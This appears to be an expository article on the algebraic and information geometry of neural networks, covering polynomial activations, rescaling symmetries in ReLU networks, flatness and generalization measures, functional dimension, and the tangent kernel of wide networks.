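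Most of this work uses the activation zʳ for a fixed whole number r and leaves out constant terms. A network with L weight matrices then applies the power L − 1 times, so every term of its output has degree r^(L−1).

### Squared neurons

With two inputs, one output and one hidden neuron that squares, the network computes

u(ax + by)² = Ax² + Bxy + Cy², where A = ua², B = 2uab and C = ub².

The coefficients satisfy B² = 4AC for any choice of weights. Conversely, the network can compute any quadratic whose coefficients satisfy this equation. For example, it can compute 4x² − 12xy + 9y², which equals (2x − 3y)². The function set is therefore a double cone in the three-dimensional space of coefficients, smooth except at the zero function. The cone has only two dimensions, although the network has three weights, because we can double a and b and divide u by 4 without changing the function.

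If we fix u at 1, the output can't be negative, and only the half of the cone with A ≥ 0 and C ≥ 0 remains. Describing this set takes inequalities as well as an equation. The Tarski–Seidenberg theorem guarantees that finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities are enough for any network of this kind.

Two squaring neurons can compute every quadratic Ax² + Bxy + Cy². For instance, xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)². Six weights now produce three dimensions, so a typical fiber is three-dimensional. Rescaling each neuron accounts for two of those dimensions. The third comes from identities such as

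x² + y² = (x cos t + y sin t)² + (x sin t − y cos t)²,

which holds for every angle t.

### Cubics that two neurons cannot compute

If the two neurons cube their inputs instead of squaring them, the output has four coefficients, for x³, x²y, xy² and y³. Near the function x³ + y³, small changes in the weights can change all four independently. The set of functions the network can compute therefore has the full dimension of 4, but it still leaves out a large part of the space.

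Real numbers have real cube roots, so we can absorb the output weights into the incoming ones and write the function as L³ + M³, where L and M are linear in x and y. This factors as

L³ + M³ = (L + M)(L² − LM + M²).

The second factor equals (L − M/2)² + ¾M², which is positive unless L and M are both zero. If L and M are not proportional, the function is therefore zero on only one line through the origin. The cubic x³ − xy² = x(x − y)(x + y) is zero on three lines, so no choice of weights produces it.

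The sign of the discriminant, a polynomial in the four coefficients, separates cubics with three distinct real roots from those with one. The network can compute the cubics with one real root and all perfect cubes, but not some limits of these functions, such as x²y. No polynomial equation in the coefficients can express this restriction, because the only one that holds for every function the network can compute is 0 = 0. The dimension of the function set therefore doesn't fully determine what the network can compute.

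More neurons solve the problem. Kileel and colleagues prove that if a function set has full dimension, doubling every hidden width lets the network compute every polynomial in the space. A full-dimensional set contains a small ball, any polynomial is a combination of two polynomials in that ball, and each half of the wider network can compute one of them. That would mean four neurons here, but three are enough:

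x³ − xy² = (4/3)x³ − (1/6)(x + y)³ − (1/6)(x − y)³.

But the same paper shows that widening other layers can't always make up for a narrow one. If a network with n inputs has a hidden layer of width 2n − 2 at a given position, then beyond some depth its function set never has full dimension, no matter how wide the other layers are.

Inequalities also appear with other activations. *Algebraic Geometry of Rational Neural Networks* (Grosdos, Robeva and Zubkov, 2025) studies the activation 1/z. With two inputs and two hidden neurons, the output is a linear function divided by a quadratic. The quadratic must factor into two real linear functions, so it can't be x² + y², for example.

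### Dimension, degree and covering number

The dimension of a function set is the number of independent directions in which a typical function in the set can move. It equals the highest rank of the Jacobian, so the Fisher metric and the function-space metric both determine it.

The degree measures how the set bends within the larger space. It is the number of points, including complex ones, at which the set meets a typical flat space of complementary dimension. A plane in three dimensions has degree 1 because a typical line meets it once. The cone B² = 4AC has degree 2.

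Suppose we train the one-neuron squared network on noise-free values of (x + y)². The input (1, 0) has target 1, so A = 1, and the input (0, 1) has target 1, so C = 1. These two conditions define a line in the space of coefficients. The line meets the cone at the two points where B² = 4, which correspond to (x + y)² and (x − y)². A third example, with input (1, 1) and target 4, rules out (x − y)². With two hidden neurons, the first two examples would leave B completely undetermined.

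Marchetti and colleagues give the general rule for how many functions fit the examples when the target is noise-free and the network can represent it. If there are fewer examples than dimensions, infinitely many functions fit. If there are as many examples as dimensions, the degree limits how many functions fit, and adding more typical examples leaves only the correct one.

Real data contain noise, and the target may lie outside the function set, so statisticians use a third quantity, the covering number N(ε). This is the smallest number of balls of radius ε that cover the set, or a bounded part of it. For a smooth set of dimension m, halving ε multiplies the number of balls by about 2ᵐ. With d for the degree, Marchetti and colleagues state the bound

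log N(ε) = O(m log(d/ε) + C),

where C depends only on the dimension of the larger space. Ignoring constants, ε = 0.01 gives 2 log 200 ≈ 10.6 for the cone and 3 log 100 ≈ 13.8 for the space of all quadratics. The degree can be much larger than 2. The 10-by-10 matrices of rank at most 3 form a set of dimension 51 and degree 877,262,100. At ε = 0.01, the degree then contributes over four times as much to log(d/ε) as ε does.

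The exact form of the bound depends on how one measures degree. In *Covering Number of Real Algebraic Varieties and Beyond* (2023), the leading term is m log(1/ε), and the logarithm of the degree multiplies the dimension of the larger space instead of m.

The link to sample size comes from adding up probabilities. For a single function with bounded loss, the chance that its average loss on n examples differs from its true average by more than ε shrinks exponentially in nε². Functions in the same small ball have similar losses, so it is enough to control one function per ball, and the total chance of failure is at most the number of balls times the chance for one. To keep that total below δ, the number of examples must grow like

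(1/ε²) log(N/δ),

with N counting balls of radius proportional to ε. The covering number enters only through its logarithm, so the requirement grows roughly in proportion to the dimension. This many examples suffice for every function in the set and every data distribution, so a particular task may need far fewer.

### The dimension for large powers

For any power activation, we can multiply a hidden neuron's incoming weights by c and divide its outgoing weights by cʳ without changing the function. Each hidden neuron therefore removes at least one dimension, which suggests the formula

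dimension = number of weights − number of hidden neurons.

Kileel and colleagues showed that the true dimension is never higher and conjectured that the two agree once r is large enough. Finkel, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Activation degree thresholds and expressiveness of polynomial neural networks*, proved the conjecture for networks in which every layer before the output has at least two neurons.

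For two inputs, two squaring neurons and one output, the formula gives 6 − 2 = 4, but the space of quadratics has only three dimensions. The table shows this case and dimensions that Kileel and colleagues computed from the rank of the Jacobian at random weights.

| Widths, input to output | Weights | Formula | Squares | Cubes | Fourth powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
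| 3, 2, 1 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 2, 3, 2 | 12 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| 2, 3, 2, 3 | 18 | 13 | 10 | 12 | 13 |
| 2, 3, 2, 3, 4 | 30 | 22 | 16 | 21 | 22 |

In the first and third rows, the formula fails only because the space of polynomials is too small. In the second row, the quadratics in three variables form a six-dimensional space, which is large enough for the six dimensions the formula predicts, but the identity with the angle t removes one of them.

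Finkel and colleagues prove that the formula holds for every power above 6m² − 6m + 1, where m is one less than twice the largest hidden width. For hidden width 2 this threshold is 37, although cubes are enough for both such networks in the table. They also show that the formula holds for squares if all layers have the same width.

### When the nearest function is singular

Training with squared error means trying to find the function in the set nearest to the target. A function's Voronoi cell consists of the targets for which it is the unique nearest function. Where the set is smooth, a function's cell contains only targets in directions perpendicular to the set. For a surface in three dimensions, the cell is therefore part of a line, and a randomly chosen target almost never lies on it. Marchetti and colleagues point out that the cell can have more dimensions where the set is singular,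 so the same function can be the best fit for a sizeable share of targets.

The half cone of functions (ax + by)² shows how. Let x and y be independent standard normal inputs and let T be the target. Moving from the zero function to a small multiple sf of some function f in the set changes the mean squared error by

−2s E[Tf] + s² E[f²].

The zero function is therefore the best fit whenever E[Tf] is zero or negative for every f in the set. For the target −x² + cy², this holds for every c up to ⅓. If the target's direction in the three-dimensional space is chosen uniformly with respect to the L2 metric, the zero function is the best fit about 21% of the time.

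But not every singular function has a large cell. If the output weight u can be negative, the set contains −f whenever it contains f, so the zero function is nearest to a target T only if E[Tf] = 0 for every f in the set. The zero function is still singular, but its cell contains only T = 0. Likewise, in the linear network with one hidden neuron, the zero matrix was singular but was the nearest matrix only to itself.

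### Rank-deficient weights and subnetworks

Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks*, prove a result about the weights instead of the functions. They call a hidden neuron inactive if its incoming or outgoing weights are all zero, and redundant if its incoming weights are proportional to those of another neuron in the same layer. A subnetwork is a weight setting with at least one such neuron. Let D be the largest width, not counting the input. If

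r > 9(D(D − 1))^(L−1),

then the Jacobian loses rank exactly at the subnetworks.

For D = 2 and L = 2, r must be above 18. For D = 10 and L = 3, r must be above 72,900, which makes the output a polynomial of degree over five billion.

The smallest case suggests that these thresholds come from the method of proof. Take two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, and let ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ be the linear functions that the neurons receive. Small changes in the weights of an active neuron change the output by ℓ₁^(r−1) times any linear function, which gives two directions. Two active neurons give four, unless

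ℓ₁^(r−1) m = ℓ₂^(r−1) n

for some nonzero linear functions m and n. If ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are not proportional, ℓ₁^(r−1) would have to divide n, which is impossible for r ≥ 3 because n has degree 1. The rank is therefore 4, the maximum. If the second output weight is zero, the second neuron contributes only ℓ₂ʳ and the rank is at most 3. So the equivalence already holds from r = 3.

With squared activations, the rank can be the highest possible even when one neuron contributes nothing to the output. Suppose the network computes x², and the second neuron receives y but has output weight zero. Small changes in the weights can then add multiples of x², xy and y² to the output, so the rank is 3, the maximum.

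Kohn and colleagues extend the factorization argument to deep networks with Mason's theorem, which limits how many repeated factors polynomials that add up to zero can have. They also show that if r > 4D(D − 1) and a network is not a subnetwork, its function determines its weights, apart from the order and scale of the hidden neurons.

This property is called identifiability. Shahverdi, Marchetti and Kohn (2025) prove a version in *Learning on a Razor's Edge* for activations that are typical polynomials with several terms. Almost every function then comes from only finitely many weight settings, so the dimension equals the number of weights. Their explicit bound on the degree is above 100 billion for a network with two hidden layers of width 2, and they expect it to be extremely loose. *Polynomial Residual Networks are Generically Identifiable* (2026) treats networks with connections that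 skip layers.

### What this implies about simplicity bias

Kohn and colleagues suggest that their theorem may help explain why training tends to find simple functions. The loss gradient never has a component along directions that leave the function unchanged to first order. Rank-deficient weights have extra such directions, so training is more constrained near them. By the theorem, for large r, a smaller network could compute the function at any rank-deficient point, so if training settles at one, it has found a simpler function.

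If a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are all zero and its activation is zero at zero, the gradient for those weights is also zero, so the network trains as if the neuron were absent. Shahverdi and colleagues show that subnetworks with neurons zeroed in this way contain critical points of the squared error for a set of targets with positive volume. They leave open whether these points are minima or saddles, which matters because minima attract gradient descent.

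In a network with one hidden layer and one output, a neuron with small weights adds uℓʳ to the output. The powers ℓʳ span the space of polynomials of degree r, so if some polynomial in that space would fit better, some choice of ℓ and of the sign of u lowers the loss, and the critical point is a saddle. But the gradient near it is tiny. Under gradient flow, making the neuron's initial weights ten times smaller multiplies the time to escape the saddle by about 10^(r−1). This factor is 10 for squares, 100 for cubes and 10¹⁸ for r = 19, the smallest power that the theorem covers for D = 2 and L = 2.

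A neuron that starts almost silent would therefore stay that way in practice. This favors small networks, but it depends on small initial weights. The theorem is no reason to expect training from typical weights to approach a subnetwork, and Kohn and colleagues say that their analysis is not dynamical. They also appeal to the local learning coefficient, which they equate with half the rank under a certain assumption. That assumption fails where two active neurons merge, although the coefficient is still lower there than at typical weights.

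Convolutional networks apply the same small filter at every position of the input. For these networks, by contrast, Shahverdi and colleagues prove that with typical polynomial activations of high degree that are zero at zero, the Jacobian has full rank except where the network computes the zero function. Smaller filters can still produce singular functions, where the function set crosses itself, but these don't create critical points in the same way. The paper cites experiments in which convolutional networks that started with almost all their weights at zero recovered and learned well. Singular functions alone therefore don't produce a bias towards subnetworks, because the rank of the Jacobian also matters.

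### A singular function that no smaller network computes

In the cases that mathematicians had fully worked out, every singular function belonged to a smaller network. Graziani (2026), in *Exceptional Singularities in Polynomial Neural Networks*, shows that this isn't always true. The simplest example has two inputs, two hidden layers of two squaring neurons each, and two outputs. It has 12 weights and a function set of dimension 8. Consider the pair of outputs

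(x² + y²)² and (x² − y²)².

One way to compute them is to form x² and y² in the first hidden layer and then square their sum and difference. Another is to form (x + y)² and (x − y)² first. From these, the second layer can form x² + y² and 2xy and square them, and the output layer then uses

(x² − y²)² = (x² + y²)² − (2xy)².

No reordering or rescaling of neurons turns one solution into the other. The Jacobian has its maximum rank of 8 at both, but the function can move in different directions at each, and together these directions span at least nine dimensions. If the function set were smooth here, with dimension 8, they would span at most eight, so the set crosses itself at this function. Removing a hidden neuron would leave a layer of width one and make the two outputs proportional, so no smaller network can compute this function.

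This example uses the identity that generates Pythagorean triples. A version of Fermat's Last Theorem for polynomials rules out the same construction for cubes and higher powers. Graziani conjectures that for any given widths, all such exceptions disappear once the powers are large enough, provided that any layers that are linear or have width one are simplified first. The threshold can be higher than 3, because a network with three inputs, 14 hidden neurons and eighth powers is also an exception.

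### What information geometry misses

When Marchetti and colleagues argue that information geometry misses fundamental aspects of networks, they mean the degree as well as singular points.

They are right that lengths don't determine the degree. A small region of the cone B² = 4AC, away from the zero function, has the same lengths as a region of a flat plane, just as a parabola has the same lengths as a straight line. Yet the cone has degree 2 and the plane has degree 1. The degree matters for counting solutions, as in the example where two data points left two functions.

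On the half cone with standard normal inputs, a circle at distance 1 from the tip (the zero function) has length about 3.6, compared with 6.3 on a plane. Measuring lengths all the way around the tip can therefore reveal the singularity. The Fisher matrix is zero at the weights a = b = 0, which produce the tip.

Defenders of information geometry can also point to its offshoot, singular learning theory, which Marchetti and colleagues describe their own program as extending. But the theory does not detect every singular function. In Graziani's example, the rank is 8 at and around both solutions, so the local learning coefficient is 4 at each, the same as for a typical function in the set. Only comparing the two solutions in function space reveals the crossing.

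Studying only the set of functions also misses effects of the weights, such as the spurious critical points of linear networks. Shahverdi and colleagues call the two notions of singularity, one for weights and one for functions, "different and incomparable".

A more practical objection is that engineers rarely use polynomial activations. Marchetti and colleagues reply that polynomial networks let researchers state and prove intuitions about networks in general, and that some real architectures have polynomial components, such as simplified attention layers. They also note that polynomials can approximate any continuous activation as closely as we like on a bounded range.

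The approximation argument works well for covering numbers, because a small change in every function barely affects how many balls are needed to cover them. It works less well for exact ranks and singular functions, because an arbitrarily small change can alter a rank or create or remove a singular function. Shahverdi and colleagues sketch how to extend some of their results to other smooth activations but leave a rigorous proof to future work. Kohn and colleagues' theorem is further from practice, since it covers only pure powers, and a single power can't approximate tanh. They suggest extending it to typical polynomials, but warn that the link between rank deficiency and subnetworks may not hold as neatly for ReLU, the activation that replaces negative numbers with zero.

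## ReLU networks whose weights can be rescaled

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged, so relu(cz) = c · relu(z) for any positive c. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. Power activations have a similar symmetry, but engineers use ReLU networks every day. The ReLU symmetry also underlies a long dispute about why these networks do well on data they have not seen.

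The smallest example is f(x) = u · relu(wx). Suppose w and all the inputs are positive, and the inputs have a mean square of 1. The weights (u, w) = (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) both compute f(x) = x. As in the linear network abx, the Fisher matrix with unit noise has rows (w², uw) and (uw, u²). Its trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, is u² + w², which is 2 for (1, 1) and about 10,000 for (100, 0.01).

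### Flat and sharp minima

Many researchers have suspected that a network generalizes well when training ends at a flat minimum, one surrounded by a wide region of weights where the loss is almost the same. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued for this in 1997. The weights at a flat minimum don't need to be specified precisely, so a short description of them is enough, and models with short descriptions tend to overfit less. In later experiments, the minima that gave better results on new data tended to be flatter.

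*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) argues that most definitions of flatness cannot explain this. One definition measures the curvature of the loss, for example by the trace of its matrix of second derivatives. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) derives that when a network fits its training data exactly and the loss is half the mean squared error, this trace equals the mean squared length of the output's gradient with respect to the weights. That is also the trace of the Fisher matrix with unit noise. If the target is x, both weight settings in the example are minima, and (100, 0.01) is 5,000 times sharper than (1, 1), although both make the same prediction on every input. Dinh and colleagues prove that if a minimum of a ReLU network has nonzero curvature, other weight settings compute the same function and have arbitrarily high curvature.

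Sharpness can also mean the largest rise in loss within a fixed distance of the minimum. Adding 0.01 to w at (100, 0.01) doubles the output, while a step of the same length from (1, 1) changes the output by at most about 1.4%.

| Weights (u, w) | Trace of the Fisher matrix | Largest rise in loss within 0.01 | θᵀFθ, for θ = (u, w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.0001 | 4 |
| (10, 0.1) | 100 | 0.005 | 4 |
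| (100, 0.01) | 10,000 | 0.5 | 4 |

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber define flatness as the size of the connected region where the loss stays low. This definition fails because that size is infinite for every minimum. In the example, the loss is below 0.005 wherever uw lies between 0.9 and 1.1. This region is an endless strip between two hyperbolas, and each tenfold increase in w adds 0.46 to its area.

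Dinh and colleagues also make a more general argument that doesn't depend on ReLU. Changing a weight's units changes the curvature but not the functions, as in the earlier example of minutes and seconds. A nonlinear change of variables can sharpen one minimum and flatten another, reversing their ranking.

Their conclusion is more cautious than their title. They accept that flatness and generalization have occurred together in experiments, but say flatness means little until one specifies the parametrization. They also found no counterexample for a version of sharpness computed by searching only a random subspace of the weights.

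The argument also doesn't show that training would reach the rescaled weights. Gradient flow keeps u² − w² constant here, as it kept a² − b² constant in the linear network, so small starting weights lead to a point near (1, 1). Gradient descent can settle at (100, 0.01) only if its learning rate is below 2/10,000 = 0.0002. Flatness could therefore predict generalization among the minima that training finds, even though it isn't a property of the function.

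### The Fisher–Rao norm

Liang and colleagues responded with a measure that rescaling can't change. Their Fisher–Rao norm is the Fisher length of the weight vector itself, the square root of θᵀFθ. For the example,

θᵀFθ = u²w² + 2u²w² + u²w² = 4(uw)²,

which is 4 for both weight settings, so the norm is 2.

The reason is homogeneity, which in the regression case gave the squared norm as (L+1)²E[f²] for L hidden layers and unit noise. Here L is 1 and E[f²] is (uw)². The trace measures the effect of changing each weight by the same amount, such as 0.01, whereas the Fisher–Rao norm measures the effect of changing all the weights by the same percentage, such as 1%. For a general loss, Liang and colleagues replace f² with the square of the product of f and the slope of the loss with respect to f. Two weight settings that compute the same function always have the same norm, whatever symmetry connects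 them.

For linear networks with p inputs, trained on N examples, they prove that the norm limits overfitting, with a bound proportional to √(p/N) that doesn't depend on width or depth. They couldn't prove an equally direct bound for ReLU networks.

Their experiments used fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. As they widened two hidden layers from 200 to 1,000 neurons, the norm stayed about constant or fell. They also replaced some or all of the labels with random ones, which a large network can memorize but not generalize from. The version of the norm that uses training labels rose with the gap between training and test performance. It was 22.7 with the true labels and 36.0 with entirely random ones. The version that uses the network's own predicted probabilities rose only from 1.6 to 2.1.

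*Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) supports the finding about width by calculating that the average norm doesn't depend on width in very wide networks. In a broader comparison, however, *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) found that the Fisher–Rao norm tracked generalization less well than the path norm, which multiplies the weights along each route from input to output and combines the products. When depth varied, the Fisher–Rao norm had a rank correlation of −0.553, while the path norm captured the effect of depth correctly.

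The formula suggests a limitation in regression. If two networks of the same depth fit the training data exactly, f equals the target on every training input. E[f²] averaged over those inputs is therefore the same for both networks, and so is the norm. This means the norm can't be used to predict which network will do better on new data, even if one curve is smooth between the training points and the other swings wildly.

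### Flatness after removing the symmetry

Other researchers have tried to remove flatness's dependence on scale. *Minimum sharpness* (2021) takes the smallest curvature trace among all rescaled versions of a network. In the example, u² + w² is never below 2|uw|, so the minimum sharpness is 2 for both weight settings. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) treats all rescaled and reordered versions of a network as one point, defines flatness on the resulting space, and proves links between that flatness and generalization.

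Removing one symmetry can leave others. For example, adding the same vector to every class's final-layer weights shifts all of a softmax classifier's logits equally, so its probabilities stay the same. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) proves that a proxy for flatness can grow without limit under such shifts, and fixes the proxy by minimizing it over them.

A more general remedy is to state which metric defines a unit step and to transform that metric along with the weights. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) credits a 2023 analysis with showing that measures of this kind are invariant for any network. The meaning of the measure then depends on the metric, and the Fisher metric can be a poor choice. At an exact fit in regression with unit noise, the curvature matrix equals F. The trace of the curvature relative to the Fisher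 metric is then the trace of F⁺F, where F⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of F, and this equals the rank of F. In the example the rank is 1 for every slope, so the measure is invariant but gives no information about how the network generalizes.

*Rényi Sharpness* (2025) calls invariance necessary but not sufficient for a useful measure. But *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) treats scale invariance as desirable without requiring it.

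### Functional dimension

Rescaling also affects how many different functions a network can represent. Marchetti and colleagues recommend measuring expressivity by the dimension of the function set rather than the number of weights. This dimension is a single number for polynomial networks, but for ReLU networks it varies across weight space.

*Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues, 2022) defines the functional dimension at a weight setting as the number of independent ways small weight changes can alter the function. Given enough inputs, this is the rank of the Jacobian. With a fixed noise level, it therefore matches the local dimensionality that Sun and Nielsen define from the Fisher matrix.

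Their example has one input, two hidden neurons and a ReLU on the output:

f(x) = relu( e · relu(ax + b) + f₂ · relu(cx + d) + g ).

Set d = −1 and the other six weights to 1. The function equals 1 up to x = −1, rises with slope 1 until x = 1, and then rises with slope 2. The positions of the two bends, the two nonzero slopes and the starting height describe every nearby function, so the dimension is 5. This is also the upper limit, because there are seven weights and each of the two hidden neurons has one rescaling that leaves the function unchanged.

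When c and f₂ are 1 and the other five weights are −1, the network computes relu(x − 2). The neuron with weights a and b has no effect on the output because it is active only for x below −1, where the sum inside the outer ReLU is negative and the output is zero. Small changes to the weights can alter only the position of the bend and the slope after it, so the dimension is 2, and the other five dimensions of weight space leave the function unchanged.

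In a tanh or polynomial network, random weights almost surely give the highest possible rank, and lower ranks occur only on thin sets such as the line where two neurons merge. In this ReLU network, the dimension is 2 throughout a region of weight space defined only by the signs of the weights. If each sign is random, one starting point in 128 lies in that region.

The dimension can even vary among weight settings for the same function. If we set a = 1, b = −3 and e = 0 in the second example, the network still computes relu(x − 2), but a small change in e now adds a bend at x = 3, and the rank is 3. Grigsby and colleagues also give examples of fibers with several disconnected pieces.

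Hidden symmetry is redundancy beyond rescaling and reordering. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) cites a proof that networks with one hidden layer have none, unless two neurons switch on at the same boundary. Deeper networks can have it in other ways. If two neurons in a later layer are active on every input they receive, they act as a linear layer, and any invertible 2-by-2 matrix can mix them. This gives four dimensions of redundancy, where rescaling alone gives two. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) proves that the function set therefore loses two more dimensions there. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) constructs networks in which no pair of consecutive layers has hidden symmetry but the whole network does.

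Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) prove in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* that if no layer is narrower than the input, some weight settings have no hidden symmetries. In their experiments with random starting weights, the probability that a network had no hidden symmetries fell towards zero as networks got deeper and rose towards one as they got wider.

### A step that no finite weights produce

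The dimension counts directions in which a function can move, but it doesn't reveal whether the function set contains its own limits. Two ReLU neurons can compute the ramp

rₙ(x) = relu(nx) − relu(nx − 1),

which is 0 for negative x, rises to 1 over a width of 1/n, and stays there. As n grows, the ramps approach a step that jumps from 0 to 1. No finite weights produce the step, because a ReLU network's output is always continuous.

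Suppose the inputs are uniform between −½ and ½. The ramp differs from the step by 1 − nx between 0 and 1/n, so the squared L2 distance is the integral of (1 − nx)², which is 1/(3n). For n = 100 the distance is about 0.058.

The Fisher length of the remaining path is also finite. Raising n by dn changes the ramp by x dn between 0 and 1/n, so with unit Gaussian noise, where Fisher length equals L2 length, this step has squared length dn²/(3n³). Adding up the lengths from n to infinity gives

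∫ dm/(√3 m^(3/2)), from n to ∞, = 2/√(3n),

or about 0.115 for n = 100. The path bends, so it is twice as long as the straight line to the step. By Fisher length, then, the missing function is a hole at a finite distance, although the weights must grow without limit to approach it. Complete certainty is a similar limit for a classifier, at a finite Fisher length but infinitely far away in logits.

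When the target is the step, any choice of weights can therefore be improved. If we train only n, half the mean squared error is 1/(6n). Gradient flow takes 14 million units of time to double n from 100 to 200. Natural gradient flow takes about 1.4 units to double n from any starting value, so the loss falls exponentially and the weights grow exponentially.

*Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender, 2018) proves that such holes occur for every activation in common use. The set of functions that a fixed architecture can represent is not closed under the L2 distance, meaning that it lacks some of its own limits. For ReLU, two neurons in the last hidden layer are enough for this to happen. The theorem covers any input distribution that isn't confined to a countable set of points.

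With finitely many training examples, a steep enough ramp matches the step exactly. For 1,000 random inputs, the nearest inputs on either side of zero are typically about 0.002 apart, so a slope of several hundred is enough. With more examples, the ramp must be steeper. Petersen and colleagues prove more generally that if the target has no best approximation in the set, the weights that come close to minimizing the training error grow without limit as the number of examples increases. Capping the size of the weights prevents this, because the functions that remain form a closed set.

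The answer also depends on how we measure distance. If the distance between two functions is their largest gap at any input, every ramp is at distance 1 from the step, because each ramp is still near 0 just to the right of zero. Petersen and colleagues prove that ReLU networks with one hidden layer form a closed set under this distance, and conjecture the same for deeper ones. Tanh networks do not form a closed set, because n · tanh(x/n) approaches the straight line x on any bounded interval, and no finite tanh network computes x exactly. For n = 10, the gap between −1 and 1 is less than 0.0034. A finite tanh network can't equal x because its output would stay bounded if we extended the inputs indefinitely.

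### Similar functions with distant weights

Nearby weights give nearby functions, at least on a bounded set of inputs. The converse, called inverse stability, is that when two functions are close, any weights that compute one are close to some weights that compute the other. Petersen and colleagues show that this fails for nearly every activation. They construct functions that shrink to zero everywhere while the weights needed to compute them grow without limit.

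Berner, Elbrächter and Grohs (2019), in *How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks*, give an explicit case with two inputs:

g(x) = k · relu(kx₁) − k · relu(kx₁ − x₂/k²).

For k = 10 and inputs between −1 and 1, the absolute value of g never exceeds 0.1. But g has a slope of 100 in a strip at most 0.001 wide, and any two-neuron network that computes it has a weight of at least 10, while the zero function needs no weights. Neither L2 nor Fisher length reflects this difference, because both are based on outputs and not on slopes.

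Comparing slopes removes this failure but leaves others. Two merged neurons can compute 2 relu(x₁). To reach the nearby function 2 relu(x₁) + 0.01 relu(x₂), the incoming weights of one neuron must change direction, so some weight must change by at least 1. Neurons with opposite incoming weights can also cause failures, because relu(z) − relu(−z) = z, and the linear terms from several such pairs can cancel.

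A badly balanced neuron can also trap training. Take a network with two inputs and one hidden neuron, and two training examples: the input (0.2, 0.8) with target 0 and the input (0.8, 0.2) with target 1. Let the incoming weights be (−1, 0) and the outgoing weight 0. The neuron is inactive on both examples, the output is zero and the mean squared error is ½. Changing each weight by less than ½ can't activate the neuron on the example with target 1, so these weights are a local minimum. The function 0.1 relu(x₁ − x₂) is close to zero but has a lower error, about 0.44. The zero function is therefore not a local minimum in the function set, and the trap comes entirely from the weights. The natural gradient doesn't help, because the Fisher matrix over these two examples is zero.

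Berner and colleagues prove that inverse stability holds for networks with one hidden layer under three restrictions. Each neuron's largest incoming and outgoing weights must have equal size, no two neurons may have parallel incoming weights, and two of each neuron's incoming weights must be positive. If the slopes of two such functions differ by at most s, then for any given weights for one function, there are weights for the other within 4√s. For example, a slope difference of 0.0001 guarantees weights within 0.04. Adding two constant inputs and one neuron lets the restricted networks represent the functions that the restrictions would otherwise rule out. Every local minimum in the restricted weights is then also a local minimum among the functions, so the trap above can't occur. They leave open whether the result extends to deeper networks.

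Tan, Long and colleagues (2023) show in *Geodesic Mode Connectivity* how differently the two distances can behave for trained networks. They trained two image classifiers separately on CIFAR-10 and reordered the neurons of one to match the other as well as possible. The loss still rose sharply along the straight line between their weights. They then placed 25 networks along the line, with the two originals at the ends, and adjusted the others to make neighbouring networks' predictions as similar as possible, which approximately minimizes Fisher length. The resulting path was longer in the weights but shorter in Fisher length, and the loss stayed low all along it on both training and test images. The adjustment used the training images but not their labels.

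## Very wide networks

Most of the difficulties in the earlier cases arose because the Jacobian changes as the weights change. For example, it loses rank when two neurons merge or when a ReLU neuron stops activating. A very wide network can fit its training data while its Jacobian stays almost the same, which makes training much easier to analyse.

### The tangent kernel

Suppose a network with one output trains on N examples. Put its predictions in a column f and the targets in a column y, so that r = f − y is the column of errors, or residuals. The Jacobian J now has a row for each example. If the loss is half the sum of the squared residuals, its gradient is Jᵀr, and gradient flow moves the weights at velocity −Jᵀr. By the chain rule, the predictions then move at velocity

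df/dt = −JJᵀr = −Kr, where K = JJᵀ.

The N-by-N matrix K is the tangent kernel. Each entry is the inner product of the weight gradients of the network's outputs on two examples, and it determines how much correcting one prediction changes the other. If K stays constant, each of its eigenvectors is a pattern of residuals that shrinks independently of the others as e^(−λt), where λ is its eigenvalue.

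A linear model with two weights shows how much these rates can differ. Let the training inputs be (0.707, 0.071) and (0.707, −0.071), which are also the rows of J. Then K has rows (0.505, 0.495) and (0.495, 0.505), and its eigenvalues are 1 and 0.01. The first corresponds to equal residuals on the two examples and the second to opposite residuals. At time 5, equal residuals have shrunk to 0.7% of their starting size, but opposite residuals are still at 95%. Because the inputs are so similar, the model learns the average of the two targets quickly and the difference between them slowly.

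Natural gradient flow multiplies the gradient by (JᵀJ)⁻¹, so the predictions move at velocity −J(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀr. Here that velocity equals −r, so both patterns shrink to 0.7% of their initial size by time 5. Gradient flow takes until time 500 to shrink the slow pattern that much.

A higher learning rate can't close this gap, because gradient descent diverges if its step size exceeds 2/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue. That limit is 2 in this example, and with a step size of 1, the slow pattern takes about 500 steps to reach 0.7%. The number of steps needed therefore depends on the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. *Convergence Properties of Natural Gradient Descent for Minimizing KL Divergence* (2025) draws a similar conclusion for families of distributions. Natural gradient flow was slower than ordinary gradient flow in one coordinate system, but the natural gradient did better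 in finite steps because it equalises the curvature.

### One spectrum for two matrices

With unit noise, the Fisher matrix is F = JᵀJ/N, which contains the same two factors as K in the opposite order. If Ku = λu, multiplying both sides by Jᵀ gives

JᵀJ(Jᵀu) = λ(Jᵀu).

So Jᵀu is an eigenvector of JᵀJ with the same eigenvalue. Jᵀu isn't zero when λ is positive, because its squared length is uᵀKu, which equals λ if u has length 1. The same argument works in reverse, so K and F have the same nonzero eigenvalues apart from the factor N. In the example, JᵀJ is diag(1, 0.01).

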